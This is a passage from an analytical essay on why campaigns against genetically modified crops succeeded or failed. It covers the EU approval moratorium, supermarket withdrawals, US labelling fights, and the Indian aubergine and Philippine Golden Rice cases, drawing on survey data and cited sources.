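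In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Gaskell writes that within three days newspapers had moved from discussing cloned animals to discussing eugenics and designer babies. In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that modified potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and weakened their immune systems. The institute suspended him and he lost his job.

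The affair became a national controversy in February 1999, when about 20 scientists publicly defended Pusztai. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, later judged his study badly flawed, and no company was selling the potatoes. But newspapers were more interested in a scientist who had lost his job after warning the public than in a dispute about rat diets. In spring 1999, American researchers reported that pollen from insect-resistant maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars in a laboratory, and Belgium discovered dioxin, a cancer-causing chemical, in its chickens and eggs.

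Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had offices in many European countries, and in the late 1990s they worked with consumer associations, churches and small farmers. The Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, destroyed a store of modified maize seed in January 1998 and used the trial that followed to argue its case. The protests were small. In one, activists dressed as superheroes took over a Monsanto office, and in another, protesters undressed at a United Nations food summit. Schurman and Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food*, describe the movement as the work of a small group of activists.

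### How far opinion moved

Most accounts of the change in public opinion rely on Eurobarometer, the EU's regular survey. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to modified food apparently rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 53 per cent in Britain. Some later accounts give 51 per cent for Britain in 1999, but Gaskell's table and Eurobarometer's own both contradict that figure.

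These percentages exclude about half the sample. Interviewers asked whether modified food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Researchers counted people as opponents if they thought it risky and answered no to the other three questions, and as supporters if they answered yes to those three, whether or not they saw a risk. They left out everyone who gave a different combination of answers or had an answer missing.

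During the campaign years, support across the EU fell sharply while firm opposition grew modestly. Supporters fell from 32 to 21 per cent of everyone interviewed, and opponents rose from 20 to 24 per cent. By 1999 more than half of Europeans held mixed or incomplete views. If people with such views are excluded from both surveys, the share opposed rose from 39 to 53 per cent.

The dates of the surveys also limit what they can show about causes. The earlier survey took place in autumn 1996, after the mad cow announcement, so the later rise does not include that announcement's immediate effect. The later survey took place in November 1999, according to *Biotechnology and the European public* (2000). By then the supermarkets had acted, and their decisions may have caused some of the change in opinion.

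In British polls, support for genetically modified food fell from 31 per cent in 1996 to 22 per cent in 1998 and 14 per cent in 2003, according to Ipsos' *GM Food Opposition Continues*. More than half of the fall came before most supermarkets acted in 1999.

### How supermarkets dropped the ingredients

Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace asked supermarkets which of their products contained modified ingredients and encouraged customers to ask too. In March 1998 Iceland, a small British frozen-food chain, announced that it would remove modified ingredients from its own-brand products. Its chief executive, Malcolm Walker, was a member of Greenpeace. As an elite ally with market power, he could give shoppers a competing product within weeks, which no member of Parliament could do.

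His rivals then had to decide whether to follow. Suppose a supermarket earned 5 pence on a ready meal, and switching to unmodified soya added a tenth of a penny to the meal's cost. Refusing to switch would lose the supermarket more money than switching if it drove away more than one customer in fifty. Hardly anyone would change supermarkets to find food that contained modified soya, so there was no opposite pressure. A determined minority was therefore enough to make switching worthwhile, and a quarter of Europeans were firm opponents in 1999.

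Switching away from modified soya cost little because soya was often a minor ingredient, such as the lecithin that keeps chocolate smooth. Manufacturers could use another oil or buy soya from Brazil, which had not yet legalised modified crops. From September 1998, EU rules also required labels on many foods containing modified soya or maize, so supermarkets that kept these ingredients would have to tell their customers.

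In March 1999 Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer joined several continental chains to find unmodified supplies, which spread the cost of testing and contracts. Tesco, Britain's largest chain, followed within weeks, as did the British branches of Unilever and Nestlé. Gaskell reports that the supermarkets acted more to protect their competitive position than for safety reasons. Their response to public anxiety increased it. People in his discussion groups said the withdrawals confirmed that they had been eating unsafe food for years without being told.

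The campaign did much worse where substitutes were expensive. Soya is a large part of the cost of raising chickens and pigs, and Europe grows little of its own. European farmers went on feeding their animals imported modified soya, and EU law never required labels on the resulting meat, milk or eggs. Some British supermarkets promised poultry raised on unmodified feed, but Tesco, Sainsbury's and Marks & Spencer dropped the promise in 2013, saying such feed had become scarce. Both cases involved the same shoppers, supermarkets and campaigners, so the difference in cost is a likely reason the outcomes differed.

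### How five governments stopped new approvals

Under a 1990 EU law, a company that wanted to sell a modified crop applied to one member state. If that country's regulators were in favour and no other country objected, the company could sell the crop throughout the EU. If another country did object, the Commission drafted a decision and put it to a committee of national officials, who voted under a system that gave large countries more votes. If the committee did not approve the draft, it went to national ministers, who used the same system. If the ministers failed to decide within three months, the Commission was supposed to adopt the draft itself.

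In January 1997 the Commission used this last power to approve an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, over the objections of most governments. The reaction discouraged it from using the power again. Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize within weeks, under a clause that let countries provisionally restrict an approved product they had reason to think dangerous. In April, more than 1.2 million Austrians, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetic engineering in food and farming. The European Parliament condemned the approval. Overturning the bans would have required another round of votes, which the Commission was likely to lose.

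In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would hold up all new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food chain. A proposal needed 62 of the 87 votes held by the 15 member countries. These five held 30, so a proposal they opposed could receive at most 57. Seven other governments promised in a separate statement to be very cautious. Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither statement.

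The table compares these positions with public opinion. Each percentage is the share of people who opposed modified food, among those who gave one of the common sets of answers. The percentages are calculated from Eurobarometer's figures for support.

| Country | Opponents, 1996 (%) | Opponents, 1999 (%) | Position in June 1999 | Greens in national government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51 | 81 | Hold up approvals | No |
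| Luxembourg | 44 | 70 | Hold up approvals | No |
| Denmark | 57 | 65 | Hold up approvals | No |
| France | 46 | 65 | Hold up approvals | Yes |
| Italy | 39 | 51 | Hold up approvals | Yes |
| Austria | 69 | 70 | Be cautious | No |
| Sweden | 58 | 59 | Be cautious | No |
| Belgium | 28 | 53 | Be cautious | No |
| Germany | 44 | 51 | Be cautious | Yes |
| Finland | 23 | 31 | Be cautious | Yes |
| Spain | 20 | 30 | Be cautious | No |
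| Netherlands | 22 | 25 | Be cautious | No |
| Britain | 33 | 53 | Signed neither | No |
| Portugal | 28 | 45 | Signed neither | No |
| Ireland | 27 | 44 | Signed neither | No |

Four of the five governments that held up approvals had publics among the most hostile in Europe. Together, the five could prevent a European majority for approval, but they could not stop the Commission from approving crops after the ministers had deadlocked. The halt lasted because the Commission chose not to use that power. The Commission had little political authority in June 1999, because all its members had resigned three months earlier over a report on fraud and mismanagement and were staying on only until their successors took over.

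### When the moratorium began and ended

Writers date this de facto moratorium differently because no law ordered the halt. Hellemans, in *Consumer Fear Cancels European GM Research*, says it began in 1998, while others say it began with the ministers' declaration of June 1999. Some say it ended in 2002, when a stricter approval law took effect, although the EU approved nothing new that year.

The last approval before the halt, for a modified carnation, came in October 1998. The next, for imports of a modified sweetcorn, came in May 2004, a month after the new labelling and tracing rules began to apply. The EU therefore went five years and seven months without an approval, and the five governments had openly committed themselves to the halt for nearly five of those years. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel later found a moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, the end of the period it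 examined.

The gap in approvals for planting was longer, lasting until 2010, when the EU accepted a modified potato that produced starch for industry. BASF, the manufacturer, stopped selling it in Europe two years later.

### Industry structure and activist culture

The sociologist Rachel Schurman thinks researchers who study protest have focused too much on governments. In *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, she names the industry's structure as a primary reason the movement succeeded in western Europe. A few supermarket chains sold much of the food in countries such as Britain. They had valuable brands and competed fiercely for the same customers, while the seed companies didn't sell to shoppers. Campaigners could do little to Monsanto directly, but they could threaten the businesses that bought crops grown from its seeds.

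Schurman and the political scientist William Munro later added culture to this account. Activists' view of the world kept them committed through years without success. *Fighting for the Future of Food* argues, according to a reviewer, that supporters and opponents lived in separate cultural worlds, and that each side found its own reasoning sensible and the other's obnoxious. This helps to explain why the industry misjudged European shoppers. In 1998 Monsanto spent about $5 million on European advertisements explaining the benefits of biotechnology, while American exporters continued to mix modified and ordinary soybeans. Gaskell interpreted the survey as showing that people wanted above all a choice about what they ate, which the mixing denied them.

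Schurman's theory fits the supermarkets' removal of modified ingredients much better than it fits the moratorium. British supermarkets moved first and went furthest, but the British government remained one of the technology's strongest supporters in Europe and signed neither declaration in 1999. Austria banned modified maize a year before the supermarket Iceland made its announcement. The campaign's two successes therefore had partly separate causes, since competition between retailers took modified ingredients off the shelves, while governments outside Britain stopped new approvals.

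### Regulation and markets together

*Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (2003), by the political scientists Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins, tries to explain the outcomes by comparing how well each side could organise in Europe and the United States, and the institutions in which they fought. Public anger made it easier for European consumer and environmental groups to act together. It also divided the industry, because retailers and food manufacturers no longer wanted to defend the seed companies. In the United States, farmers, food companies and seed companies stayed on the same side.

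European institutions then gave the strictest countries more influence. In the EU's single market, a product legal in one country is supposed to be legal in all, and each national ban broke that rule. The Commission could restore the single market either by forcing Austria to accept modified maize or by tightening the rules for everyone until Austria was satisfied. Forcing Austria had failed by 1999, so companies that wanted to sell across Europe had reason to accept tighter rules.

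This account explains the timing better than Schurman's. The rules became stricter after the national bans and the split in the industry, and the EU began approving products again once it had tightened them. The account also explains why a rise in support between 1999 and 2002 did not end the moratorium. Among the people in Eurobarometer's comparison, support rose from 47 to 63 per cent in Britain and from 35 to 45 per cent in Denmark. Approvals remained blocked because the ministers had made them conditional on new laws.

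But Bernauer and Meins take public anger as their starting point, and the campaign's influence depends on what caused that anger. In *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, the political scientist Grace Skogstad attributes much of it to a wider crisis of confidence. She argues that this crisis gave authority to opponents of modified crops, who connected the crops' unknown risks to demands for more open and accountable government. On this view, the campaigners used an opportunity that mad cow disease had created.

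### Were governments protecting their farmers?

American officials and farm groups often suspected that European governments were using safety as an excuse to keep out American crops. Some of the trade figures are consistent with that suspicion. American farmers planted maize varieties that the EU had not approved, and exporters did not separate them from approved varieties. As a result, American maize exports to Europe, once worth about $200 million a year, almost disappeared, and European maize growers lost a competitor.

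However, the restrictions' effect on trade is weak evidence of their motive, and other facts fit the theory badly. The maize that Austria and Luxembourg banned came from a Swiss company, and the moratorium held up applications from German, French and Belgian companies as well as from Monsanto. The moratorium also kept modified seed from European farmers, including French maize growers, whose main organisation wanted it. Soya imports, which were worth far more than maize imports, continued because the EU had approved the modified variety in 1996.

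The Commission also thought the dispute was hurting European industry. It complained that the public's "unjustified fears and prejudice" were driving biotechnology companies out of the EU, according to CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU*. Protectionism may have made the moratorium easier for some ministers to accept, but a government that mainly wanted to help its farmers and companies would probably not have chosen this policy.

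### Did Green parties make the difference?

Green ministers were natural elite allies for the campaign, but their presence in government did not determine whether a country held up approvals. Green parties had opposed genetic engineering since the 1980s, and by June 1999 they belonged to the national governments of Finland, France, Germany and Italy. Three of the five countries that held up approvals had no Greens in government, while Germany and Finland had them but signed only the milder statement. In November 1997 the French government, whose environment minister was the Green politician Dominique Voynet, announced that farmers could plant the same Swiss maize that Austria had banned.

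A government therefore did not need Green ministers to join the block, and having them did not guarantee that it would. Green ministers may still have affected the block's vote total. Without France and Italy, the other three countries would have had only 10 votes and would have needed at least 16 more to block a proposal. Voynet probably helped change France's position after 1997, but French opposition had also risen by 19 points.

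The campaign probably had its greatest influence on supermarkets. Modified tomato purée had sold well after the mad cow announcement, so fear about food does not by itself explain why supermarkets gave up modified ingredients two or three years later. By then campaigners had found out which products contained the ingredients, recruited the head of one chain and taught shoppers to ask about modified food. The campaign's influence on the moratorium is harder to separate from that of national politics. Austrians and Danes were already hostile to modified crops in 1996, and their governments might have objected to some of them without the campaign. But those governments could not have blocked approvals without France or Italy, where public opinion turned against the crops during the campaign.

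### From the WTO ruling to the national opt-out

The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the moratorium at the WTO in 2003 and won in September 2006. The panel found that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that six countries had banned approved products without adequately assessing the risks. It did not decide whether modified food was safe. The ruling had little practical effect, because approvals had resumed two years earlier and the EU did not make every country lift its ban.

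National governments kept failing to agree, and after 2004 the Commission began to use the power it had left unused in 1999, approving dozens of modified crops for import, mostly as animal feed. Planting remained rare. In 2015 the EU let each country forbid planting an approved crop on its territory for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. By that October, 17 of the 28 countries had done so, along with the governments of Scotland, Wales, Northern Ireland and the French-speaking part of Belgium.

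The opt-out let a country keep modified crops out of its own fields without needing a blocking group or stopping other countries from growing them. By 2018 European farmers were planting roughly 100,000 hectares a year, nearly all of it insect-resistant maize in Spain, compared with more than 70 million hectares in the United States. Bernauer (2003), in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*, had wondered whether agricultural biotechnology would become as unpopular and uneconomical as nuclear power, and in European farming it did.

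Public hostility outlasted the moratorium. In 2005, among Europeans whose answers fitted one of the common patterns, 58 per cent were opponents. The survey by then included ten new member states. Eurobarometer's researchers suggested that the moratorium itself might have alarmed people, who could reasonably ask why governments had stopped approvals if there was no problem. Most people would not have bought modified food even if it had been cheaper or officially approved.

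### The gene-editing law of 2026

Scientists have since developed more precise methods, such as gene editing. Tools such as CRISPR, which two researchers described in 2012, can change a plant's DNA at a chosen place without leaving any gene from another species. The change can be identical to a natural mutation, in which case no laboratory test can tell the two apart. The Confédération paysanne and other groups argued in court that the old rules should still cover such plants, and in July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice agreed.

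On 17 June 2026 the EU changed the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, with limits on the size and number of the changes. Once regulators confirm that a plant qualifies, the rules for genetically modified organisms no longer apply to it, so companies need no special risk assessment and do not have to label the food. They must still label the seed, and the plant appears in a public database. Organic farmers may not use these plants.

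All other edited plants fall into category 2. They still need authorisation, labelling and tracing, and governments may forbid farmers to plant them. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, even if their DNA would otherwise qualify. These are the traits companies put into the first modified crops. Plants with genes from species they could not breed with remain under the old law. Europe still has no simplified route for edited farm animals or microorganisms, according to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026).

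The campaigners have therefore lost the argument over many new plants but kept what they won in the 1990s. GMWatch, a group that opposes genetically modified food, concedes the loss in its *Review 606* but says the industry has not managed to undo the restrictions on older crops.

The campaigners' opponents were in a stronger position in 2026. Seed companies had lost the support of supermarkets and food manufacturers by 1999, but 30 organisations from across the European food industry welcomed the 2026 law, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). ISAAA promotes agricultural biotechnology, but the main European farm lobby, Copa and Cogeca, also called the law a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. Supporters could also promise shoppers benefits such as low-gluten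 wheat, an example given in the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Both changes fit the earlier explanations, which attribute the campaign's success partly to a divided industry and partly to crops with no visible benefit to consumers.

The law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but edited plants remain under the old rules until it applies on 17 July 2028. In September 2026 a coalition of plant breeders, farmers, food companies and traders asked the EU's courts to strike it down. They object that it leaves shoppers without labels and governments without the power to ban category 1 crops, according to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*. Their lawyer acknowledges that the court may not admit the case, because the requirements for a direct challenge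 are strict.

Opponents have had more success in Britain, which left the EU in 2020 and relaxed its rules for gene-edited plants. GMWatch reports that in June 2026 the High Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully by dropping mandatory labelling and tracing. As in the 1990s, the campaigners had their best result when they argued that shoppers should be able to choose.

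## Genetically modified crops in the United States, India and the Philippines

Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth also campaigned in the United States, using many of the arguments they used in Europe, but American farmers planted modified varieties on most of their soybean, maize and cotton land. American opponents did stop a modified potato and a modified wheat. Indian campaigners failed to stop modified cotton but stopped modified aubergine, and Philippine campaigners failed to stop modified maize but later stopped Golden Rice. Because campaigns both succeeded and failed within each country, national culture and trust in officials cannot explain the different outcomes.

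### Early approval in the United States

In late 1986 four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George Bush to ask for regulation. They expected federal rules to reassure the public, according to *Biotechnology Food* (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen, 2001). The government divided the work among three existing agencies under existing laws, so campaigners had no bill in Congress to defeat.

By 1992 new managers at Monsanto wanted to move faster, and the government again did what the company wanted. Under a policy Vice President Dan Quayle announced that May, companies could sell modified foods without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They could decide what to test and did not have to label the foods. Several FDA scientists had argued for compulsory tests.

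The FDA's decision not to require tests and labels for genetically modified food removed a stage at which American opponents could have blocked it, but also gave campaigners abroad an argument. The activist Jeremy Rifkin told small groups in more than 30 countries that Americans were about to sell untested, unlabelled food. He later said that he would have found it harder to mobilise opposition if the FDA had required tests and labels.

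American farmers adopted genetically modified seeds quickly because they saved work and chemicals. By 1999 modified plants made up half of the country's soybean crop. The United States had its own trigger event in 2000, when Kraft's taco shells turned out to contain StarLink, a modified maize that regulators had not approved for people to eat. A large recall followed. But by then modified ingredients may have been in more than half of American grocery products, and a government that wanted to halt the technology would have had to take on farmers, grain traders and food manufacturers at the same time.

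### Labelling votes from California to Congress

American campaigners turned to the smaller demand that companies label modified food. In 2012 they put it to Californian voters as Proposition 37 and argued, as campaigners had in Europe, that shoppers had a right to know what they were eating. Polls in September showed about 60 per cent in favour. Opponents then spent roughly $46 million, about five times what supporters raised, with most of the money coming from seed and food companies. They warned that labels would make groceries more expensive. The measure lost by 51.4 per cent to 48.6.

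The vote was so close that the advertising probably decided it, although support for ballot measures often falls as an election approaches. Washington State rejected a similar measure in 2013, and Oregon rejected one in 2014 by fewer than a thousand votes out of about 1.5 million.

Vermont's legislature passed a labelling law in 2014 without needing a referendum. National food companies did not want to print separate packets for such a small state, so some began labelling their products across the country, while others asked Congress for help. In July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect, President Barack Obama signed a federal law that overrode it. The new law gave campaigners mandatory national disclosure of modified ingredients, but companies could provide it through a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone and that many would never notice. The government's rules, which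 became compulsory in 2022, also exempted many refined oils and sugars.

### The potato that McDonald's refused

Monsanto's NewLeaf potato contained a bacterial gene that made the plant poisonous to the Colorado potato beetle. American farmers planted 10,000 acres of it in 1996 and about 50,000 in 1999, out of roughly a million acres of potatoes.

In spring 2000, fast-food chains including McDonald's were quietly telling their suppliers to stop using Monsanto's genetically modified potato, according to *Monsanto's Biotech Spud Is Being Pulled from the Fryer at Fast-Food Chain* (Kilman, 2000). J. R. Simplot, which made much of McDonald's French fries, and the crisp maker Frito-Lay told their farmers not to grow it. One of the country's largest growers gave it up after Procter & Gamble, which made Pringles, asked how soon he could supply only conventional potatoes. Output of the modified potato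 fell by about 80 per cent that year, according to *Monsanto drops its biotech potato*, and Monsanto stopped selling the seed in 2001.

Most food executives thought the technology was safe. Kilman explains that they gave up the modified potato largely because it was the easiest modified crop to remove. Nearly all American potatoes were conventional, so buyers could switch at little cost. Half of soybeans were modified, and soybeans went into far more products. Frito-Lay and McDonald's could please worried customers by refusing modified potatoes and keep using soybeans.

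The campaign was only one cause of the potato's collapse. Grist reported that farmers were lukewarm about the potato because the seed was expensive, and it never had more than 5 per cent of the market. But planting had grown fivefold in three years before the buyers refused it, so price alone does not explain the sudden collapse. The refusal lasted into the 2010s, when McDonald's said it had no plans to buy a modified potato that Simplot had developed.

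### The wheat that export customers refused

Monsanto also developed a wheat that survived its weedkiller, but shelved the project on 10 May 2004. No regulator had rejected the wheat. The FDA's *Biotechnology Consultation Note to the File BNF No. 000080* (2004), which records the agency's safety consultation, is dated ten weeks after Monsanto's decision.

Unusually, the opponents of modified wheat included farmers who already grew other modified crops. CropChoice reported that buyers in Europe and Japan had told these farmers they would not buy modified wheat. Mills and traders mix grain from many farms, so a farmer who never planted the new seed could still lose those customers. The Canadian Wheat Board, which then had the sole right to export wheat from western Canada, also opposed the crop.

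The Western Producer's *Monsanto shelves GM wheat* (2004) reported a dispute over who deserved credit for Monsanto's decision. Monsanto spokesperson Trish Jordan conceded that a lack of support from farmers had played a role but said pressure from Greenpeace and similar groups had no impact. Monsanto also said farmers were planting almost 25 per cent less spring wheat than in 1997. The National Farmers Union, a Canadian group, called the opposition "overwhelming".

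Jordan's distinction between farmers and activists is hard to maintain. Farmers objected because foreign customers did, and European customers objected partly because campaigners had spent years turning them against modified food. So the American and European results are not independent, and the European campaign had some of its effect on the Canadian prairies.

Monsanto also had little to lose. It spent about $5 million on wheat in 2003–04, roughly 1 per cent of its research budget, according to Down To Earth's *Rounded up*. The farmers' fears later proved reasonable. When a few of the unapproved plants turned up in an Oregon field in 2013, Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases of American wheat. Argentina approved a modified wheat but did not let farmers sell it commercially until Brazil, its main customer, agreed to import the flour.

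### Cotton and aubergine in India

In 1998 Indian activists burned trial plots of cotton modified to produce its own insecticide, four years before the government approved the crop. Farmers liked the cotton enough to plant it illegally, and in 2001 officials discovered thousands of hectares growing from unauthorised seed in Gujarat. By 2010 more than 90 per cent of Indian cotton farmers grew modified varieties.

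The seed company Mahyco, which was 26 per cent owned by Monsanto, then put a similar gene into aubergine, known in India as brinjal. The plant would poison a caterpillar that bores into the fruit, which farmers otherwise control by spraying often. In October 2009 the government's expert committee recommended approval but left the final decision to ministers because it was so important. Jairam Ramesh, the environment minister, was given the decision.

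Ramesh published the committee's report and held public meetings in seven cities between 13 January and 6 February 2010. Almost 8,000 people came, including farmers, scientists, doctors, students and housewives. He chose two of the cities because they were in the main aubergine-growing states and two because farmers nearby had years of experience with modified cotton. Many cotton growers spoke in favour of the technology. People who attend such meetings tend to have strong opinions, so the meetings could not measure what most Indians thought.

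He also wrote to state governments, which control agriculture under India's constitution. Every state that replied urged caution. Kerala asked for a national moratorium of at least fifty years, while West Bengal wanted its own experts to study the report first. Five of the states that replied together grew about 71 per cent of India's aubergines.

On 9 February Ramesh imposed a moratorium until independent studies satisfied "both the public and professionals". Outlook India's *A Moratorium On The Release Of Bt-Brinjal* gives his reasons in full. He cited disagreement among scientists, opposition from the states, negative public feeling and a lack of urgency. He also objected that the developers had carried out the safety tests themselves. India is the original home of the aubergine, and he was concerned that the new plants might crossbreed with or displace thousands of local varieties. He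 also cited fears that Monsanto would control the food supply. He rejected a limited release with labels because nobody could have enforced it in Indian markets.

One of his reasons was that this would be the first modified vegetable introduced anywhere in the world, but Americans had eaten modified tomatoes and potatoes in the 1990s. His claim that there was no urgency was true for the government, which faced no shortage of aubergines, but less obviously true for farm workers who sprayed the crop with insecticide.

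The campaign probably had a large influence on this decision. The experts had recommended approval, and Ramesh did not have to hold hearings. But the states' opposition also gave him strong reasons to refuse, and nobody can tell how many states would have objected without the campaign. The moratorium has lasted much longer than most concessions to protest. In April 2024 cotton was still the only modified crop Indian farmers could legally grow, and the Supreme Court had put a modified mustard on hold, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Rollout of Vitamin A enhanced GMO Golden Rice in the Philippines blocked* (2024).

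### Bangladesh's opposite choice

Bangladesh approved aubergines with the same gene in October 2013, and twenty farmers planted them the following year. By 2018 more than 20,000 farmers were growing them.

Bangladeshis eat as much aubergine as people in neighbouring West Bengal, and campaigners in Bangladesh made objections similar to those in India. But a public research institute had bred the modified varieties and distributed the seed, which farmers could save and replant, so opponents found it harder to argue that a foreign company would control the crop. The agriculture minister, Matia Chowdhury, also supported the modified aubergine. A later randomised trial found that farmers who grew it harvested more and spent less on pesticides, which suggests that the Indian moratorium left growers worse off. In both countries one determined minister could decide the matter, which helped opponents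 in India and supporters in Bangladesh.

### Golden Rice in the Philippine courts

Golden Rice contains added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A severe lack of vitamin A can blind children and makes them more likely to die of infections such as measles. The state-run Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) developed local varieties with the International Rice Research Institute and named them Malusog ("healthy") Rice. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to allow farmers to grow Golden Rice commercially.

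The opponents included MASIPAG, a network of Filipino farmers and scientists, as well as Greenpeace, a peasants' union and a children's rights group. They had objected at each stage since 2017 without stopping the permits. In October 2022 they asked the Philippine Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The court issued the writ and sent the case to the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) to hear evidence and decide.

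On 17 April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and an insect-resistant aubergine because of scientific disagreement and weak oversight. Officials had admitted at the hearings that nobody was independently monitoring the crops, and the judges saw no reliable way to track them after planting. One judge asked whether shops would have to label the crops. A witness replied that Golden Rice is recognisable by its yellow colour, but the modified aubergine looks like any other.

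Some of the same groups had already gone to court over the aubergine. The Supreme Court ruled for them in December 2015 but dismissed the case seven months later because the field trials had ended. In 2021 the government introduced quicker procedures under which commercial permits never expired, so developers could no longer wait out a lawsuit in the same way. The Court of Appeals cited the permanent permits as a further reason to intervene.

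PhilRice stopped production and appealed. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025 and the halt remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Supporters of the technology have since presented their arguments to judges outside court. ISAAA and the industry group CropLife Philippines organised a two-day event for members of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals, with lectures and a visit to a seed plant, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026).

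Protesters in the Philippines uprooted a trial field of genetically modified maize in 2001, but the government approved the crop the next year. The area planted grew from about 11,000 hectares to 741,000 by February 2025. When it was 709,000 hectares, it made up about 85 per cent of all land under maize, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *Legal obstacles hamper adoption of genetically modified crops*. A survey of four provinces, cited by ISAAA, found that adopting insect-resistant maize raised farm productivity by an average of 30 per cent, although the seed cost about twice as much. Hundreds of thousands of farmers now had a reason to oppose any attempt to take the crop away. Golden Rice, by contrast, offered growers no higher yield, and its intended beneficiaries were poor children who had never eaten it.

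### Did the delay cost lives?

Advocates of Golden Rice regard its opponents' success as a disaster. In 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates asked Greenpeace in a letter to end its opposition and suggested that the campaign might amount to a crime against humanity. The letter had no visible effect on the Philippine case, so elite scientific allies were not enough for the rice's supporters either.

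The nutritional argument for Golden Rice is that it could supply vitamin A to poor families without changing their habits, because they already eat rice every day. Dubock (2025), a member of the Golden Rice Humanitarian Board, which promotes the crop, points out in *Nutrition, Rice, and Public Health* that poor families in rice-eating countries can seldom afford meat, eggs or milk. He adds that the body is poor at converting the beta-carotene in many vegetables into vitamin A. According to GMA News, PhilRice estimates that a serving of Golden Rice supplies 30 to 50 per cent of the average daily requirement of the vitamin.

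Opponents told Philippine officials that Golden Rice contained negligible beta-carotene, which broke down quickly in storage, and cited a study from India. They also argue that malnutrition comes from poverty. In June 2026, MASIPAG made that argument against another modified rice and called for higher wages and lower prices instead of "techno-fixes" (Davao Today, *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*, 2026). Higher incomes would help, but a child who lacks vitamin A could benefit from Golden Rice in the meantime. A stronger objection is that the Philippines already distributes vitamin A capsules, so Golden Rice would prevent only the cases that capsules and other foods miss. No large trial has yet shown that eating it reduces blindness or deaths among children.

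Some of the best-known estimates of the harm from delaying Golden Rice are impossible or nearly impossible. GMWatch's *GM Golden Rice could save a million kids a year* collects several of them. President Bill Clinton said that the rice could save 40,000 lives a day. That would be 14.6 million a year, more than the number of children under five who died of any cause in 2000. Dubock equated each month of delay with 50,000 blind children, or 600,000 a year. The World Health Organization usually estimates that 250,000 to 500,000 children worldwide go blind from vitamin A deficiency each year, and no crop would reach all of them.

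More careful estimates are still large. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that Indians had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because of the delay. They assumed that Indian farmers could have started growing Golden Rice around 2002, but the first version contained little beta-carotene, and breeders abandoned a later one because its yields were disappointing. PhilRice did not apply to test the version it now uses until February 2017. Advocates reply that strict biosafety rules, which campaigners had demanded, also slowed the breeding.

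The campaigners are most clearly responsible for the delay since April 2024, when their lawsuit stopped a crop that regulators had approved. The harm depends on how many families would have grown or bought yellow rice by now, which nobody knows. If the rice works as PhilRice expects, some Filipino children have probably gone without vitamin A because of the ruling, though far fewer than in the widely quoted estimates.

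### What separates the crops

| Crop | Who was already profiting | Cost to those who refused | Who could refuse alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American soybeans | Farmers | High by 1999 | Nobody | Widely planted |
| American potatoes | A few farmers | Low | Each large buyer, for its own supply | Withdrawn in 2001 |
| North American wheat | Nobody | Low | Importing countries | Shelved in 2004 |
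| Indian cotton | Farmers with illegal seed | High | The government, on paper | Widely planted |
| Indian aubergine | Nobody | Low | The environment minister | Moratorium since 2010 |
| Philippine maize | Nobody at first, then many farmers | Low at first, then high | Regulators, then courts | Widely planted |
| Golden Rice | Hardly anyone | Low | The courts | Halted in 2024 |

The campaigns won where somebody could reject the crop without anyone else's agreement and lose little by it. McDonald's could buy other potatoes, Japanese millers could buy other wheat, and India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, had no growers of the modified aubergine to compensate. The way campaigners framed their demands explains much less. They demanded labels in both California and the Philippines, but California voters rejected the demand and Philippine judges adopted it.

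Refusing a genetically modified crop can harm people other than those who refuse it, even when the refusers themselves lose little. Indian farmers kept spraying insecticide, and any harm from the Golden Rice ruling falls on poor children, who took no part in the decision. People seldom organise to defend a technology they have never used, even if they would benefit from it. Cotton growers who had already profited from genetically modified seed did come to Ramesh's meetings and say so.

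The Philippines approved genetically modified maize in 2002, even though nobody there depended on it yet and the government could have refused it with little disruption. This gave campaigners an opportunity, but they still needed an official or buyer willing to act on it. The legal remedy they later used against Golden Rice did not exist until 2010, when farmers had been growing modified maize for years.

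The same groups now face another modified rice, which has extra iron and zinc. It received its commercial permit on 27 April 2026, according to PhilRice, and MASIPAG wants the government to suspend it. If the earlier crops are a guide, MASIPAG is more likely to succeed before farmers start to depend on the seed.

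## Lethal autonomous weapons

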